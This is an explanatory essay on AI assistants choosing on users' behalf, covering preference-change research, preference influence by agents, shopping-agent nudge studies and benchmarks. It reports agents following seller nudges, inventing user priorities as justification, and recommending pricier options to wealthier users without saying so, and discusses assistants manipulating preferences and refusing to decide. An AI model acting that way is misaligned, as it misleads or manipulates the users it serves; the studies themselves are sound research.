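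Psychologists usually explain this in one of two ways. According to cognitive dissonance theory, turning down something good is uncomfortable, and people ease the discomfort by deciding that they like the chosen item more. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like by observing what they do. A shopper who remembers buying a shampoo may conclude that she likes it, even though she chose it because she was in a hurry.

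In 2010, Chen and Risen objected that the experiment could produce the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Dana's true liking is 7.4 for a Thai restaurant and 6.6 for a Greek one. Her ratings vary a little from day to day, and on Monday she gives both a 7. If she then has to pick one, she will probably pick the Thai restaurant, because she likes it more. When she rates them again on Friday, her ratings will on average be 7.4 and 6.6. The gap of 0.8 appears after her choice, but the choice didn't cause it.

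*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) confirmed this with a computer simulation. The simulated people had fixed preferences, and their ratings included random noise. The ratings still spread apart after a choice, most of all when the choice was difficult, as cognitive dissonance theory predicts for real people.

Researchers have since designed experiments that avoid the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 of these experiments, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). It found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. An earlier review by Izuma and Murayama had put the effect at 0.26. So choosing something does seem to make people like it more, though not by much.

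### When a computer makes the choice

One way to avoid Chen and Risen's problem is to make people choose blindly. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there. They then told participants that two of the names would flash on a screen too briefly to read, and asked them to choose the one they preferred. In fact, only meaningless symbols appeared. After each choice, the screen showed two destinations and marked one as the participant's choice. People later rated the destinations marked as their choices higher than before, although their preferences couldn't have guided those choices. Their ratings of the rejected destinations didn't change.

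The researchers repeated the experiment with two other groups, of 19 and 20 people, but told them that a computer would choose. Ratings didn't change for the destinations the computer selected or for those it rejected. Sharot and colleagues conclude that a choice changes people's preferences only if they believe they made it themselves.

The groups were small and nobody went on holiday. It is also unclear how long such changes last. Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) found in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* that people still gave higher ratings to destinations they had chosen two and a half to three years earlier, if the choice had been difficult. Again, a computer's choices had no effect. But only 18 people returned for the later ratings, and some of the data on the computer's choices came from the 2010 study. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a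 Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a Singaporean experiment with faces, found no remaining differences in ratings after two weeks.

The kind of choice matters too. Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, used the same trick with pictures of faces. People liked a face more after they had supposedly chosen it as the one they preferred, even when the researchers had told them their choices were random. Their liking didn't rise when the task was to choose the face they liked less or the rounder face. If Dana clicks "approve" on a pick just to be done with it, she may not be making the kind of choice that changes liking.

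A person's sense of freedom may also affect how much they like what they choose. Shang, Tao and Wang (2016), in *Don't Always Prefer My Chosen Objects*, asked students to imagine that they and a friend had each chosen three small items, such as a mug or a pen. In a test of reaction times, students associated their "own" items more readily with pleasant words. The effect was weaker among students who generally felt less free in their choices, and among those the researchers prompted to feel deprived of autonomy. This doesn't necessarily apply to handovers, because a user who freely hands over a choice may not feel deprived of autonomy.

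### A test with real money

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, doubted that these effects extend to economic decisions. Most earlier studies used imaginary choices between vaguely described options, such as the name of a holiday destination, and measured ratings instead of later choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large online experiment with lotteries that could pay real money.

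Participants first made eight easy choices, each between a target lottery and another lottery. A typical target paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. For some participants, chosen at random, the other lottery was always plainly worse, so they chose the target. For the rest, it was always plainly better, so they rejected the target. Everyone then chose between each target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the targets should have picked them more often this time than those who had rejected them.

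Among the 586 people in the main analysis, those who had chosen the targets before chose them 6.05 times out of 8 on average, almost the same as the 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

This is good evidence that choosing something doesn't by itself change what people do when the options are clear and money is at stake. But the first choices were obvious, so they didn't express anyone's taste, much like choosing the rounder face. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say their experiment doesn't settle what happens after choices that involve a trade-off. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research in which choices changed preferences most often when people's initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Choosing may therefore have little effect on how Dana feels about $800, but more on how she feels about temples in Japan.

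### What a user may lose by delegating

If people grow to like what they choose but not what a computer chooses for them, then delegating removes one way they form preferences. The choices they delegate may also be the ones that would have changed their preferences most. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* describes the change as particularly large after difficult choices, and Steffel and Williams found that people are more likely to delegate when a choice feels difficult.

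Losing this effect may not be bad for the user. People in the blind-choice experiment came to like some destinations more for no good reason. Sharot and colleagues suggest, though, that the effect is useful because it commits people to a decision and stops them from dwelling on the alternatives. Without it, Dana might be a little less content with her lunch but more likely to notice that it isn't very good.

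Dana may lose more by not learning from the choices she hands over. When she compares two hotels, she may discover that she cares about noise but not breakfast. Kanwal and Tran trace this idea to the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that people adjust their goals as they act and see the results. Comparing options also gives her practice. If she has compared health plans even once, she knows that a low premium can come with a high deductible, and she is more likely to catch a bad pick next year. If she never compares them, she will depend on the assistant to tell her when it has made a mistake. It is plausible that people who repeatedly hand over choices get worse at choosing, but none of the experiments above measured this.

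The computer-choice experiments are also limited because their participants never visited the destinations. In nearly every handover, the user experiences what was picked, as Dana does when eating the lunch. People can come to like something through experience, or just because they own it, even if someone else chose it.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. In two of its experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The difference also appeared among participants who had originally asked for a person, so talking to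 the AI changed what people wanted even when they hadn't chosen it.

People may have given these answers because the conversation was fresh in their minds. Shi and colleagues therefore also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The participants' preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The study is about emotional support, so it doesn't show that letting an AI pick lunch for a month would change anyone's taste in food.

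A user may also become more willing to delegate. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people repeatedly used an AI system to coordinate with others, and their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 on a seven-point scale. They may have learned what the system did well, or simply got used to it.

Few studies have followed people who delegate to AI over time, and none of these measured whether people's tastes changed in the things an assistant chose for them. The claim that repeated handovers weaken a user's preferences therefore rests mainly on short experiments without AI assistants.

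### How an assistant can mistake its picks for the user's taste

An assistant that aims at inferred preferences has a further problem, because it uses Dana's experience to estimate what she wants, and its own picks supply much of that experience.

In the earlier example, 20% of people like Dana are "keepers", who would pay $1,600 a year to stay with their doctor. The assistant picks plan C, which doesn't include her doctor. Dana doesn't object, and the assistant records C as her choice. The noisy-choice formula then lowers the chance that she is a keeper from 20% to 8%. If the same thing happens the next year, the chance falls to 3%, and after a third year it is below 1%. The estimate now almost rules out that Dana is a keeper, although she hasn't chosen anything.

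The error is also hard to undo. At the start, the assistant would have picked A if she had chosen the plan with her doctor twice. After three years of recording its own picks as hers, it would pick A only if she chose the plan with her doctor five times.

Dana's silence is weak evidence that she isn't a keeper, since a keeper is more likely to object to losing her doctor. If 90% of savers and 70% of keepers would accept C without comment, one accepted pick should lower the chance that Dana is a keeper only from 20% to 16%. Reading too much into her silence could also narrow what the assistant offers her, and Matz and colleagues found that personalised agents already narrow the range of a person's choices.

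When a user hands over every decision, the assistant also can no longer learn from their choices, which are its best source of information about what they want. Ellis and Huang found that an agent learned at least as much from most people's choices as from their written instructions.

So far the assistant has only misjudged Dana, but her preferences could also change until its guess becomes correct. In *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, Hornsby and Love (2020) modelled how such a change can happen when people choose for themselves. In the model, choosing an option makes a person like its features more, and therefore also like other options that share them. They simulated someone who started with no preference between two types of product. A few early choices happened to favour one type, and after 10,000 choices the simulated person had a strong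 preference for it.

Hornsby and Love's experiments with people support the idea that one choice can influence other preferences. Participants voted for one of two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They were more likely to agree with a political view that their candidate later revealed, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing. Hornsby and Love also cite a study of 283,000 British shoppers, who became more likely to repeat a choice the more times they had already repeated it. This is weaker evidence, because the shoppers might simply have found products they liked.

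The model covers free choices, so it may not apply to picks that Dana merely accepts. But if experiencing them has a similar effect, the assistant's first guesses could determine her later tastes, much as the early accidents did in the simulation. The assistant would then predict her accurately, but that wouldn't be evidence that its first guesses were right.

### Initial, current and final preferences

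If an assistant can change what Dana wants, someone has to decide which of her preferences it should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this question. (The lead author is not the Carroll who studied pension forms.) In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. It should refuse under her initial preferences but order under her current ones. If it aims for her to end up satisfied, it might do best by soothing her health worries until she enjoys fast food without guilt.

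Carroll and colleagues extend a standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. In the usual version, a fixed reward function represents what the person wants. In theirs, the person's preferences can change at every step, and the agent's actions can affect how they change. A simplified version of the score that the assistant tries to maximise is:

total = Σ R(pₜ, θ)

Here pₜ is the assistant's pick on day t, and R measures how good that pick is according to preferences θ. The sum runs over all days. The difficulty is deciding whether θ should be the user's preferences on the first day, on the day of each pick, or on the last day.

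Suppose Dana rates noodle soup 7 and curry 4. If the assistant orders ten curries, she will come to love curry and rate it 9 from then on. If it keeps ordering soup, her tastes won't change. The table gives the totals over 100 lunches.

| Preferences that count | Soup every day | Curry every day | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 700 | 400 | Soup |
| Current, on the day of each lunch | 700 | 850 | Curry |
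| Final | 700 | 900 | Curry |

The first ten curries score 4 each and the other 90 score 9 each by her preferences at the time, for a total of 850. All 100 score 9 by her final preferences, for a total of 900.

An assistant that chooses by a user's initial preferences never lets her discover that she could love curry. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in". Updating the assistant's information about her from time to time may not help, because once her preferences are locked in, she may sincerely ask for more of the same.

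An assistant that serves the user's initial preferences may still change them. In another of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will encourage him to write, and will keep encouraging him after he comes to dislike being a poet.

An assistant that judges each choice by what the user wants at that moment can score higher by making the user easier to please. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the assistant shows him some, he will come to believe them and want more. The first one scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so the total is positive from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks follow roughly this standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

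Judging by final preferences gives the assistant even more freedom to influence the user, because her earlier opinions don't count. Suppose Dana needed 60 curries before she liked them. By her current preferences, curry would then score only 60 × 4 + 40 × 9 = 600, and the assistant would stay with soup. By her final preferences, curry would still score 900, so the assistant would put her through 60 lunches she didn't enjoy. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on judgements people make afterwards and so can reward flattery. Conversation data from Sharma and colleagues suggest that high ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

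The numbers in the table could be exactly the same if, instead of Dana learning to love curry, which sounds like a good change, the assistant had got Dana used to an expensive restaurant chain that pays the assistant's developer. Carroll and colleagues note that in their own examples, a change in the story can make the same influence seem welcome or sinister, so the mathematics alone can't always identify the right standard.

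### Limits on influence

Having the assistant plan over a shorter period would remove some of its reasons to influence the user. If it considered only today's lunch, it would have no reason to accept a 4 now to get a 9 later. But a short horizon can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, and an assistant that ignores tomorrow has no reason to avoid it.

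Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under one standard, picks are judged by the preferences the user would have had without the assistant. This avoids lock-in but gives up the chance to improve Dana's tastes. After several years of handovers, nobody could say what she would have liked without the assistant. Another standard allows only behaviour that every possible version of the user would consider at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. If Dana would have eaten soup without the assistant, her initial self would object to the curry, so the assistant couldn't order it every day even though she would come to love it.

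In many cases, an assistant can meet this last standard only by doing nothing, because even picking soup again may strengthen the user's taste for soup. But doing nothing doesn't help a user who has asked for a pick.

Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose limits on it. For example, an assistant could maximise its estimate of the user's well-being, but only in ways she would still endorse at the end. It also couldn't set her short-term wants against her longer-term commitments. If Dana wants to lower her blood pressure, it shouldn't give her a taste for salty lunches, however much she enjoys them.

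Endorsement at the end has the same weakness as final preferences, because the assistant may have influenced the person endorsing. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including limits on manipulation. Their proposal is a sketch, and someone would still have to measure these things and decide how much influence is too much. But combining limits is more promising than using any single standard, because an assistant that got around one limit could still be constrained by another. For the largest decisions, such as having a child, the assistant should leave the choice with the user, as argued earlier.

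### The value of trying something new

An assistant that always picks what it thinks Dana will like best may never find out that she would like something else more. Suppose her usual restaurant pleases her 50% of the time, and a new one would please her either 60% or 30% of the time, with equal probability. The assistant's best guess for the new restaurant is 45%, so on any single day it should pick the usual one. If it does so 100 times, Dana will have about 50 good lunches.

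Now suppose the assistant tries the new restaurant ten times and, for simplicity, that ten tries are enough to show which kind it is. The assistant then picks the better restaurant for the other 90 lunches.

| Strategy | Good lunches if the new restaurant pleases her 60% of the time | Good lunches if it pleases her 30% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the usual restaurant | 50 | 50 | 50 |
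| Ten tries, then the better one | 60 | 48 | 54 |

The ten tries produce 4.5 good lunches on average instead of 5, so Dana loses only half a good lunch to the trial. Over the whole period, she gains ten good lunches if the new restaurant is better and loses two if it is worse.

Ten lunches wouldn't be enough to tell for sure, because even the worse kind of restaurant can do well by chance. If the assistant switches only when Dana likes at least six of the ten, the average is about 52, which is still a gain but only half as large.

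Trying things is worthwhile only if enough later picks can benefit from what was learned. Even if ten tries revealed everything, it would take 20 picks in total for the gains to offset the losses. Dana makes that many within a month of working lunches, but she can change her health plan only once a year, so it would take 20 years, ten of them spent experimenting.

The example also assumes that the new restaurant has a fixed chance of pleasing Dana. If she comes to like it partly because she keeps eating there, the assistant is shaping her taste as well as discovering it, so it has reason to ask her about the food and compare her later reactions with her first ones.

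### Variety, returned choices and reasons that teach

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to record who made each choice and give much more weight to the ones Dana made herself. An unprompted request for curry is better evidence of her taste than 40 bowls of soup she merely accepted.

The assistant can also add some variety where a bad pick does little harm and the user can reverse it. It should try something new for her lunch before it tries a new hotel for her only holiday of the year, and it should respect anything she has ruled out. Variety works best when the options differ enough for the assistant to learn something, since picking five similar noodle shops would teach it little about whether she likes curry.

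Another remedy is to occasionally hand a choice back to the user. If the assistant offered Dana two options for one lunch in every 25, she would make ten choices in 250 working days, which would take her perhaps ten minutes a year. The options should be ones she might like about equally, because the assistant learns the most from close choices, and they are also the most likely to help her form her own taste. If she replies "just pick" again, the assistant should pick.

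Users could also decide in advance which choices they want to keep for themselves. Wheeler and colleagues suggest letting people set separately how much of a task an AI agent carries out, how much it leads and who has the final say. Dana could then leave her groceries entirely to the assistant but have it only suggest music, because she enjoys finding music herself.

Finally, an assistant can give reasons that teach the user something. Saracay and colleagues argue that agents should help users construct preferences instead of just asking for them. If the assistant tells Dana "I picked A because it suits you", she learns nothing she could use next year. A better reason is that C is cheaper in a healthy year, but a bad year would cost her $10,400 with C and $5,800 with A. She would then know what to look for in any health plan and could judge the next pick herself.

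The assistant's reasons can influence her too. If it always mentions her doctor first, Dana may come to care more about keeping that doctor than she otherwise would. The assistant can reduce this risk by also giving her the main reason against the pick, and one sentence is usually enough.

All of these remedies require some effort from a user who wanted to be left alone, and many choices aren't worth learning about. Dana doesn't need a favourite brand of printer paper. Sunstein's defence of choosing not to choose applies here, because handing over dull decisions gives her more time for the ones she cares about. She may use that time to develop richer tastes in music.

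This objection holds for most single handovers. It is weaker when a choice recurs often, when the options differ in ways Dana would notice, or when she would mind losing the ability to choose for herself. Lunch meets the first two conditions, so some variety is worthwhile even if she never wants to discuss lunch. She chooses a health plan only once a year, which is too rarely to experiment, and a mistake is expensive. A short explanation is therefore worth more to her than variety, and she can skip it.

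## Presenting the pick and checking what it served

After choosing plan A, the assistant has to tell Dana. She handed over the choice to save effort, so a long message would defeat the purpose, but she can't object to something she doesn't know about.

### What to tell the user

The assistant could write: "I'd take plan A. It costs about $800 a year more than C on average, but a bad year would cost you $5,800 with A and $10,400 with C. I've assumed you couldn't pay more than $6,000. If you could, and you don't mind changing doctors, I'd take C. I haven't enrolled you yet, and you can switch until Friday."

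The assumption matters most, because Dana knows her savings and the assistant is guessing at them. The alternative should be the next-best plan. If the message compared A only with a plan nobody would want, A would look good and Dana would learn nothing.

Listing all three health plans would leave Dana to make the choice she had just asked the assistant to make, and she won't learn much from a glance at them. A short list is more useful when the user can judge the options at a glance and the assistant can't predict their taste, as with photos of three hotel rooms.

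The simplest way to make a pick easy to undo is to leave time before it becomes final. If Dana has authorised the agent to enrol her by Friday, it could tell her the pick on Tuesday and enrol her on Thursday. If the agent has to buy immediately, it can pay extra for the option to cancel. Suppose a non-refundable room costs $300, a refundable one costs $20 more, and one user in ten cancels. The option to cancel then saves $30 per user on average, which is more than the extra $20, so the refundable room is worth buying.

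An agent also needs a reason to think it is allowed to complete a purchase. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a test in which the user wants the agent to buy a suitable product and disturb her only if necessary. A second, cheaper model reads only her main concern and the product information. If the information doesn't clearly resolve the concern, the system only lets the agent ask for confirmation. For Dana, the second model could look for her doctor's name in the plan's directory and stop the enrolment if it isn't there.

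Users can help by stating limits. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on vague instructions, found that agents followed constraints less well when these were unclear, and seldom asked about them. It advises users who are short of time to state first what the agent may and may not do, then the result they want, then the background. The paper did not test this advice, but the advice suggests that if Dana adds only a few words to "just pick one", they should be "but don't enrol me".

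### Why disclosure doesn't make a pick good

Research on defaults suggests that users won't resist a pick just because the assistant explains what it is trying to achieve. In *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, Lemken (2021) reviewed 61 studies and concluded that transparent defaults work about as well as non-transparent ones. The studies covered very different kinds of behaviour, and Lemken's search for them ended in April 2020, before people could ask AI agents to choose their insurance.

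If the same holds for assistants, an honest assistant loses little by disclosing its aims. But disclosure then also does little to protect users, since people who keep a good default after learning its purpose may keep a bad one too. Suppose the assistant tells Dana that its developer earns a commission on plan B. She has a reason to be suspicious, but she still doesn't know which plan is better, and finding out would take the afternoon she wanted to save.

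A well-chosen reason can also make people too comfortable with a recommendation. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people about their values and then showed them three AI advisers discussing everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the decision that fitted the person's values but gave reasons that didn't. Another gave fitting reasons for the opposite decision, for example by telling a devoted parent to take a promotion because the money would help the children. The third gave both a fitting decision and fitting reasons. When people chose which adviser to consult, they picked the one with fitting reasons and the opposite decision 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

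Some participants may have wanted a sympathetic challenge, which is a good reason to consult someone. The researchers also inferred the "fitting" decision from a questionnaire, so it may not have been the one the person would have made. People were more careful about giving the advisers power, with the share who wanted none of them rising from 12% for consulting on a new task to 38% for letting one act. Still, an assistant could probably use Dana's concern for her health to make plan B's gym sound like a good reason to pay $1,400 more.

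### The swap test

The reason an assistant gives for a pick may not be what produced it. A swap test checks this by presenting the same choice twice with one change that shouldn't matter, such as listing the plans in a different order. If the pick changes, the order influenced it, whatever reason the assistant gave.

An assistant's answers vary somewhat between runs, so a tester needs many runs to tell whether the order of the options affects its pick. Suppose an assistant picks A in 70 of 100 runs when A comes first and in 45 of 100 when A comes last. If order had no effect, a gap of 14 points or more would occur in only about one in 20 such tests, so the 25-point gap is good evidence of an effect. With only ten runs in each order, even a 40-point gap could be luck.

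A tester can also change something that should matter, to find out which target the assistant follows:

| What the tester changes | Target that should respond most |
|---|---|
| The order of the three offers | None |
| The insurer's adjectives, with the facts unchanged | Reported satisfaction on the day |
| Dana's record of past choices | Inferred preferences |
| The bill in a bad year | Long-run interests |

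The last two rows overlap because a larger bill could also change what Dana would have chosen, so the tester has to compare how strongly the assistant responds to each change.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each trial, an agent compared two product pages in a simulated shop and put the one it judged better in the cart. In most trials the user had stated no preferences, so the setting resembles a user saying "just pick". The researchers varied which page the agent saw first and added a sentence to one page, for example that the product was a best seller.

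When both products had the same price and rating, the added sentences made agents roughly 10 to 60 percentage points more likely to choose the product that had them in 14 of the 17 models. The order of the products also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product shown first, while most of the other models that responded to order tended to choose the second.

Thirty people made 1,500 choices between products whose prices and ratings differed. An added sentence moved their choices by 9.9 points, and order had no significant effect. With the same products, the added sentences moved Claude Sonnet 4 by 37 points and GPT-4.1 by 30, much more than they moved people, but moved o3 by only 8.

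Following such a sentence isn't always a mistake. A best seller may be slightly better than its rival, and "buy one, get one free" is a real benefit. An agent also needs some way to choose between two equal products. The problem is that sellers write these sentences, so they get to make that choice.

A single line about the user drastically changed the agents' behaviour. When they were told that the user didn't trust experts, expert endorsements lost nearly all their effect. When told that the user had a tight budget, the agents chose mostly on price. If Dana mentions that money is tight, an assistant that reacts this way may pick the cheapest plan without considering her doctor.

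In these tests, models from 2024 and 2025 chose between two products in one shop. An earlier study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), also found models more susceptible than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information. Asking the models to reason step by step changed their choices but didn't fix the problem.

### Sellers' rankings and the cost of searching

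Newer agents have the same weakness in more realistic shops. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built two versions of each of nine simulated marketplaces, one with eight common selling techniques, including sponsored slots, biased rankings and fees that appear late, and one without them. Both versions had the same products, prices and requests, and agents could find every relevant fact before buying. Exactly one product was best on everything the user had asked for.

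Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of runs without the selling techniques and 17.3% with all eight at once. Combining them makes this a stress test, but a single technique could also greatly reduce how often an agent bought the best product. In the general-retail shop, GPT-5.6 Sol with low reasoning effort always bought the best product without any techniques, but only 63% of the time with sponsored placement alone.

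In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 afterwards, but purchases rose from 0 to 48. The slot therefore affected how the agents judged the product as well as whether they noticed it.

Inspecting more options takes time and computing power, so an agent has to stop somewhere. In a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol with high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of runs without the techniques, but in none of the 50 runs with them, where it always stopped on the first page. Stopping at a good product is sensible if the order is neutral, but a seller who controls the order can exploit an agent that does this.

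A seller can also make one important fact harder to find. When only a product's own page gave the full price, GPT-5.6 Terra made a worse purchase in 35 of 60 runs, each time choosing the product for which the price shown first was misleadingly low. Health plan sellers could easily do the same, because the premium is usually prominent and the list of doctors may be several clicks away.

The researchers also tested requests that named two equally important qualities, such as a laptop's weight and battery life, in both orders. Of the products they had inspected, the agents usually bought the one that was best on the quality named first. They did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The agents explained that the user wanted to prioritise the first quality, although no user had said so. If an assistant tells Dana it picked C "since cost matters most to you", she should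 check whether she ever told it that.

Li and colleagues then made agents write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave them a tool for checking whether they had searched enough and resolved the important facts. In the large shop with the selling techniques present, Sol's success rate rose from 0% to 80%. Putting similar advice in its instructions raised the rate only to 13%.

This remedy is harder to use after a handover, because the agent would have to fill the list of requirements with its own guesses about Dana and then stick to them. *CAVEAT* also covers only requests with one right answer, so it can't measure how well an agent picks when the user hasn't said what she wants.

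### Agents that know how rich the user is

An agent's pick can also depend on private information that the user never meant it to use. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the profiles or emails of 32 invented users, who differed in their finances, work, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. They prompted the models to act in the user's best interest and gave them neutral requests such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". For each request, the model recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health plans or computer science PhD programmes.

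Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every area with reliable data. The table shows the difference in average price between recommendations to wealthy users and to users in financial trouble, for four models with full access to the profiles.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month | PhD programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
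| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

The insurance gap for Claude Opus 4.8 comes to $3,408 a year, more than Dana would pay for plan C in an average year. Most of it came from wealthy users, who got plans costing $172 a month more than those picked by an agent with no personal information, while poorer users got plans costing $14 less.

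These gaps don't prove that the agents served anyone badly. A wealthy traveller may prefer business class, and an assistant should consider whether Dana can pay a $10,400 bill. But the insurance results look odd from her position. Wealthy users tended to get lower deductibles and more comprehensive cover, even though a high deductible could ruin someone with little in savings. An agent that equates "poor" with "cheapest premium" would pick C for Dana, which she couldn't afford in a bad year.

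The agents' picks are harder to defend when the user asked for the cheapest option. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything besides price. Giving a numerical price limit nearly removed the gap for most of the capable models, so giving a number can help a user who cares about price.

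Restricting the agent's access to personal data had mixed results. Blocking financial information removed most of the gap, but blocking employment information raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%. When agents could read only emails, Claude Opus 4.8's flight gap was $248 after two emails and $59 with the full inbox. An agent limited to two emails might choose the two about money and learn little else about the user.

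The users were invented, and all were either wealthy or struggling. Priyanshu and colleagues measured prices but not how well the options would have suited the users. The study therefore can't distinguish good personalisation from overcharging, except where the user had stated a goal.

### Whether the assistant should have picked at all

A swap test can show what influences a pick, but some decisions may not be the assistant's to make. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models support people's ability to shape their own lives. It used 500 simulated messages for each of six kinds of behaviour. GPT-4.1 wrote the messages, and o3 marked the answers by deducting points for specified faults.

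In the test of deferring important decisions, a user asks the assistant to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, gives a reason like stress for not deciding alone, and promises to act on the answer. The average score was 38.7%. Anthropic's models averaged 60.7% and OpenAI's 21.2%, but OpenAI's ranged from 48.8% for o3 to about 2% for GPT-4.1 Mini. A typical answer hesitated somewhat and then recommended a course of action.

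The simulated user hands over a decision, and the benchmark penalises the assistant for making it. Sturgeon and colleagues argue that one message contains too little information for such a decision, and that people should remain the source of their own actions. Their argument is convincing for quitting a job, but much less so for choosing one of three health plans by Friday. An assistant trained to maximise this score might refuse to pick for Dana, and she could end up with no plan.

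The researchers also had 468 people mark a sample of answers. o3's marks agreed with the average human mark most closely on this test, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the people used much the same marking scheme as o3, so this agreement is better evidence that the rule is clear than that it is right.

Another of the six tests is more like Dana's attachment to her doctor. A simulated user cares about something unusual, such as palindromic numbers, and must weigh it against a conventional benefit such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, averaging 23.3%, although they did best at deferring decisions. So an assistant that readily hands big decisions back to its user may still push them towards conventional goals.

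The models in the study are old now, and all the users were simulated. Sturgeon and colleagues expect many effects on people's agency to be too subtle and slow for a benchmark of single messages to capture.

### What an agent's choices can't reveal

A company has far more records of its agents' picks than of its users' reasons. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) explains why even millions of successful picks may not reveal what users want. Suppose two customers ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and the same hotel is best for both. The bookings look identical, so the hotel can't use them to tell whether guests would prefer soundproofing or better transport links.

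In a version of Gupta's argument with dollar figures, soundproofing would be worth $50 more than transport links to each guest who wants quiet and $30 less to each guest with a meeting. If s is the share of guests who want quiet, the average advantage of soundproofing is:

advantage = $50 × s − $30 × (1 − s)

The result can be anything from −$30 to $50, and soundproofing is the better investment only if s is above 37.5%. If agents for both kinds of guest book the hotel equally often, the hotel can't learn anything about s from bookings, however many it collects. It needs to find out another way, such as by asking the guests.

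Gupta accepts that people's own bookings can be just as ambiguous. The same problem arises when testing for an assistant's target. All three targets lead to the noodle soup, so 250 soup orders won't reveal which one the assistant follows. A tester needs choices where the targets lead to different picks, such as the health plans.

Gupta also sent 4,800 requests to two small OpenAI models, which chose among four invented options for simulated users with known preferences. GPT-5.4 Mini found the best option 73% of the time and GPT-5.4 Nano 56%. Yet in 36 comparisons of two future product changes, neither model's choices ever established which change the users would value more. Even perfect choices wouldn't have established this with the same amount of data. The statistical method was very cautious, however, and the experiment can't show how many of the comparisons would have been settled with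 more data.

The models' choices alone gave a clear answer in none of the nine comparisons per model. When the models also reported each user's top priority, three comparisons had a clear answer. A simple program that read the priorities directly from the request gave a clear answer in seven. Gupta therefore proposes a "decision receipt", which records the information behind a choice and labels it by source.

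A user who hands over a choice may not have stated any preferences to record, but the assistant can still use a receipt to separate facts from guesses. In Dana's receipt, it could note that she has three offers and must choose by Friday, that the insurer's directory lists her doctor in plan A, and that the $6,000 limit is the assistant's guess.

### Checking Dana's pick

The receipt should also state what the assistant was aiming for and what it expects to happen. If it picked A to protect Dana's long-run interests, it might expect her yearly costs to stay below $6,000. A tester should run the swap tests before she enrols, while the pick can still change. Four further checks use what happens afterwards:

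| Check | What to collect | Target it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often users like Dana reject or change the pick | Inferred preferences | Users may keep a bad pick through inertia or because they never saw the alternatives |
| Delayed rating | Dana's rating after a year, once she knows what the other plans would have cost | Reported satisfaction | She may have got used to poor service or had a lucky year |
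| Agreement with her own later choice | The plan she chooses next autumn before seeing the assistant's new pick | Inferred preferences | A year with plan A may have changed her tastes, or her circumstances may have changed |
| Realised cost | Her premiums and medical bills for the year | Part of her long-run interests | One year is mostly luck, and bills leave out her health and worry |

An immediate rating isn't on the list because Dana would give it before she had any experience of the plan.

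A company can make the override rate more informative by varying what users see. Suppose 4% of users override plan A when the message names only A, and 15% do so when it also describes C. The 11-point difference suggests that many users in the first group kept A only because they didn't know about C.

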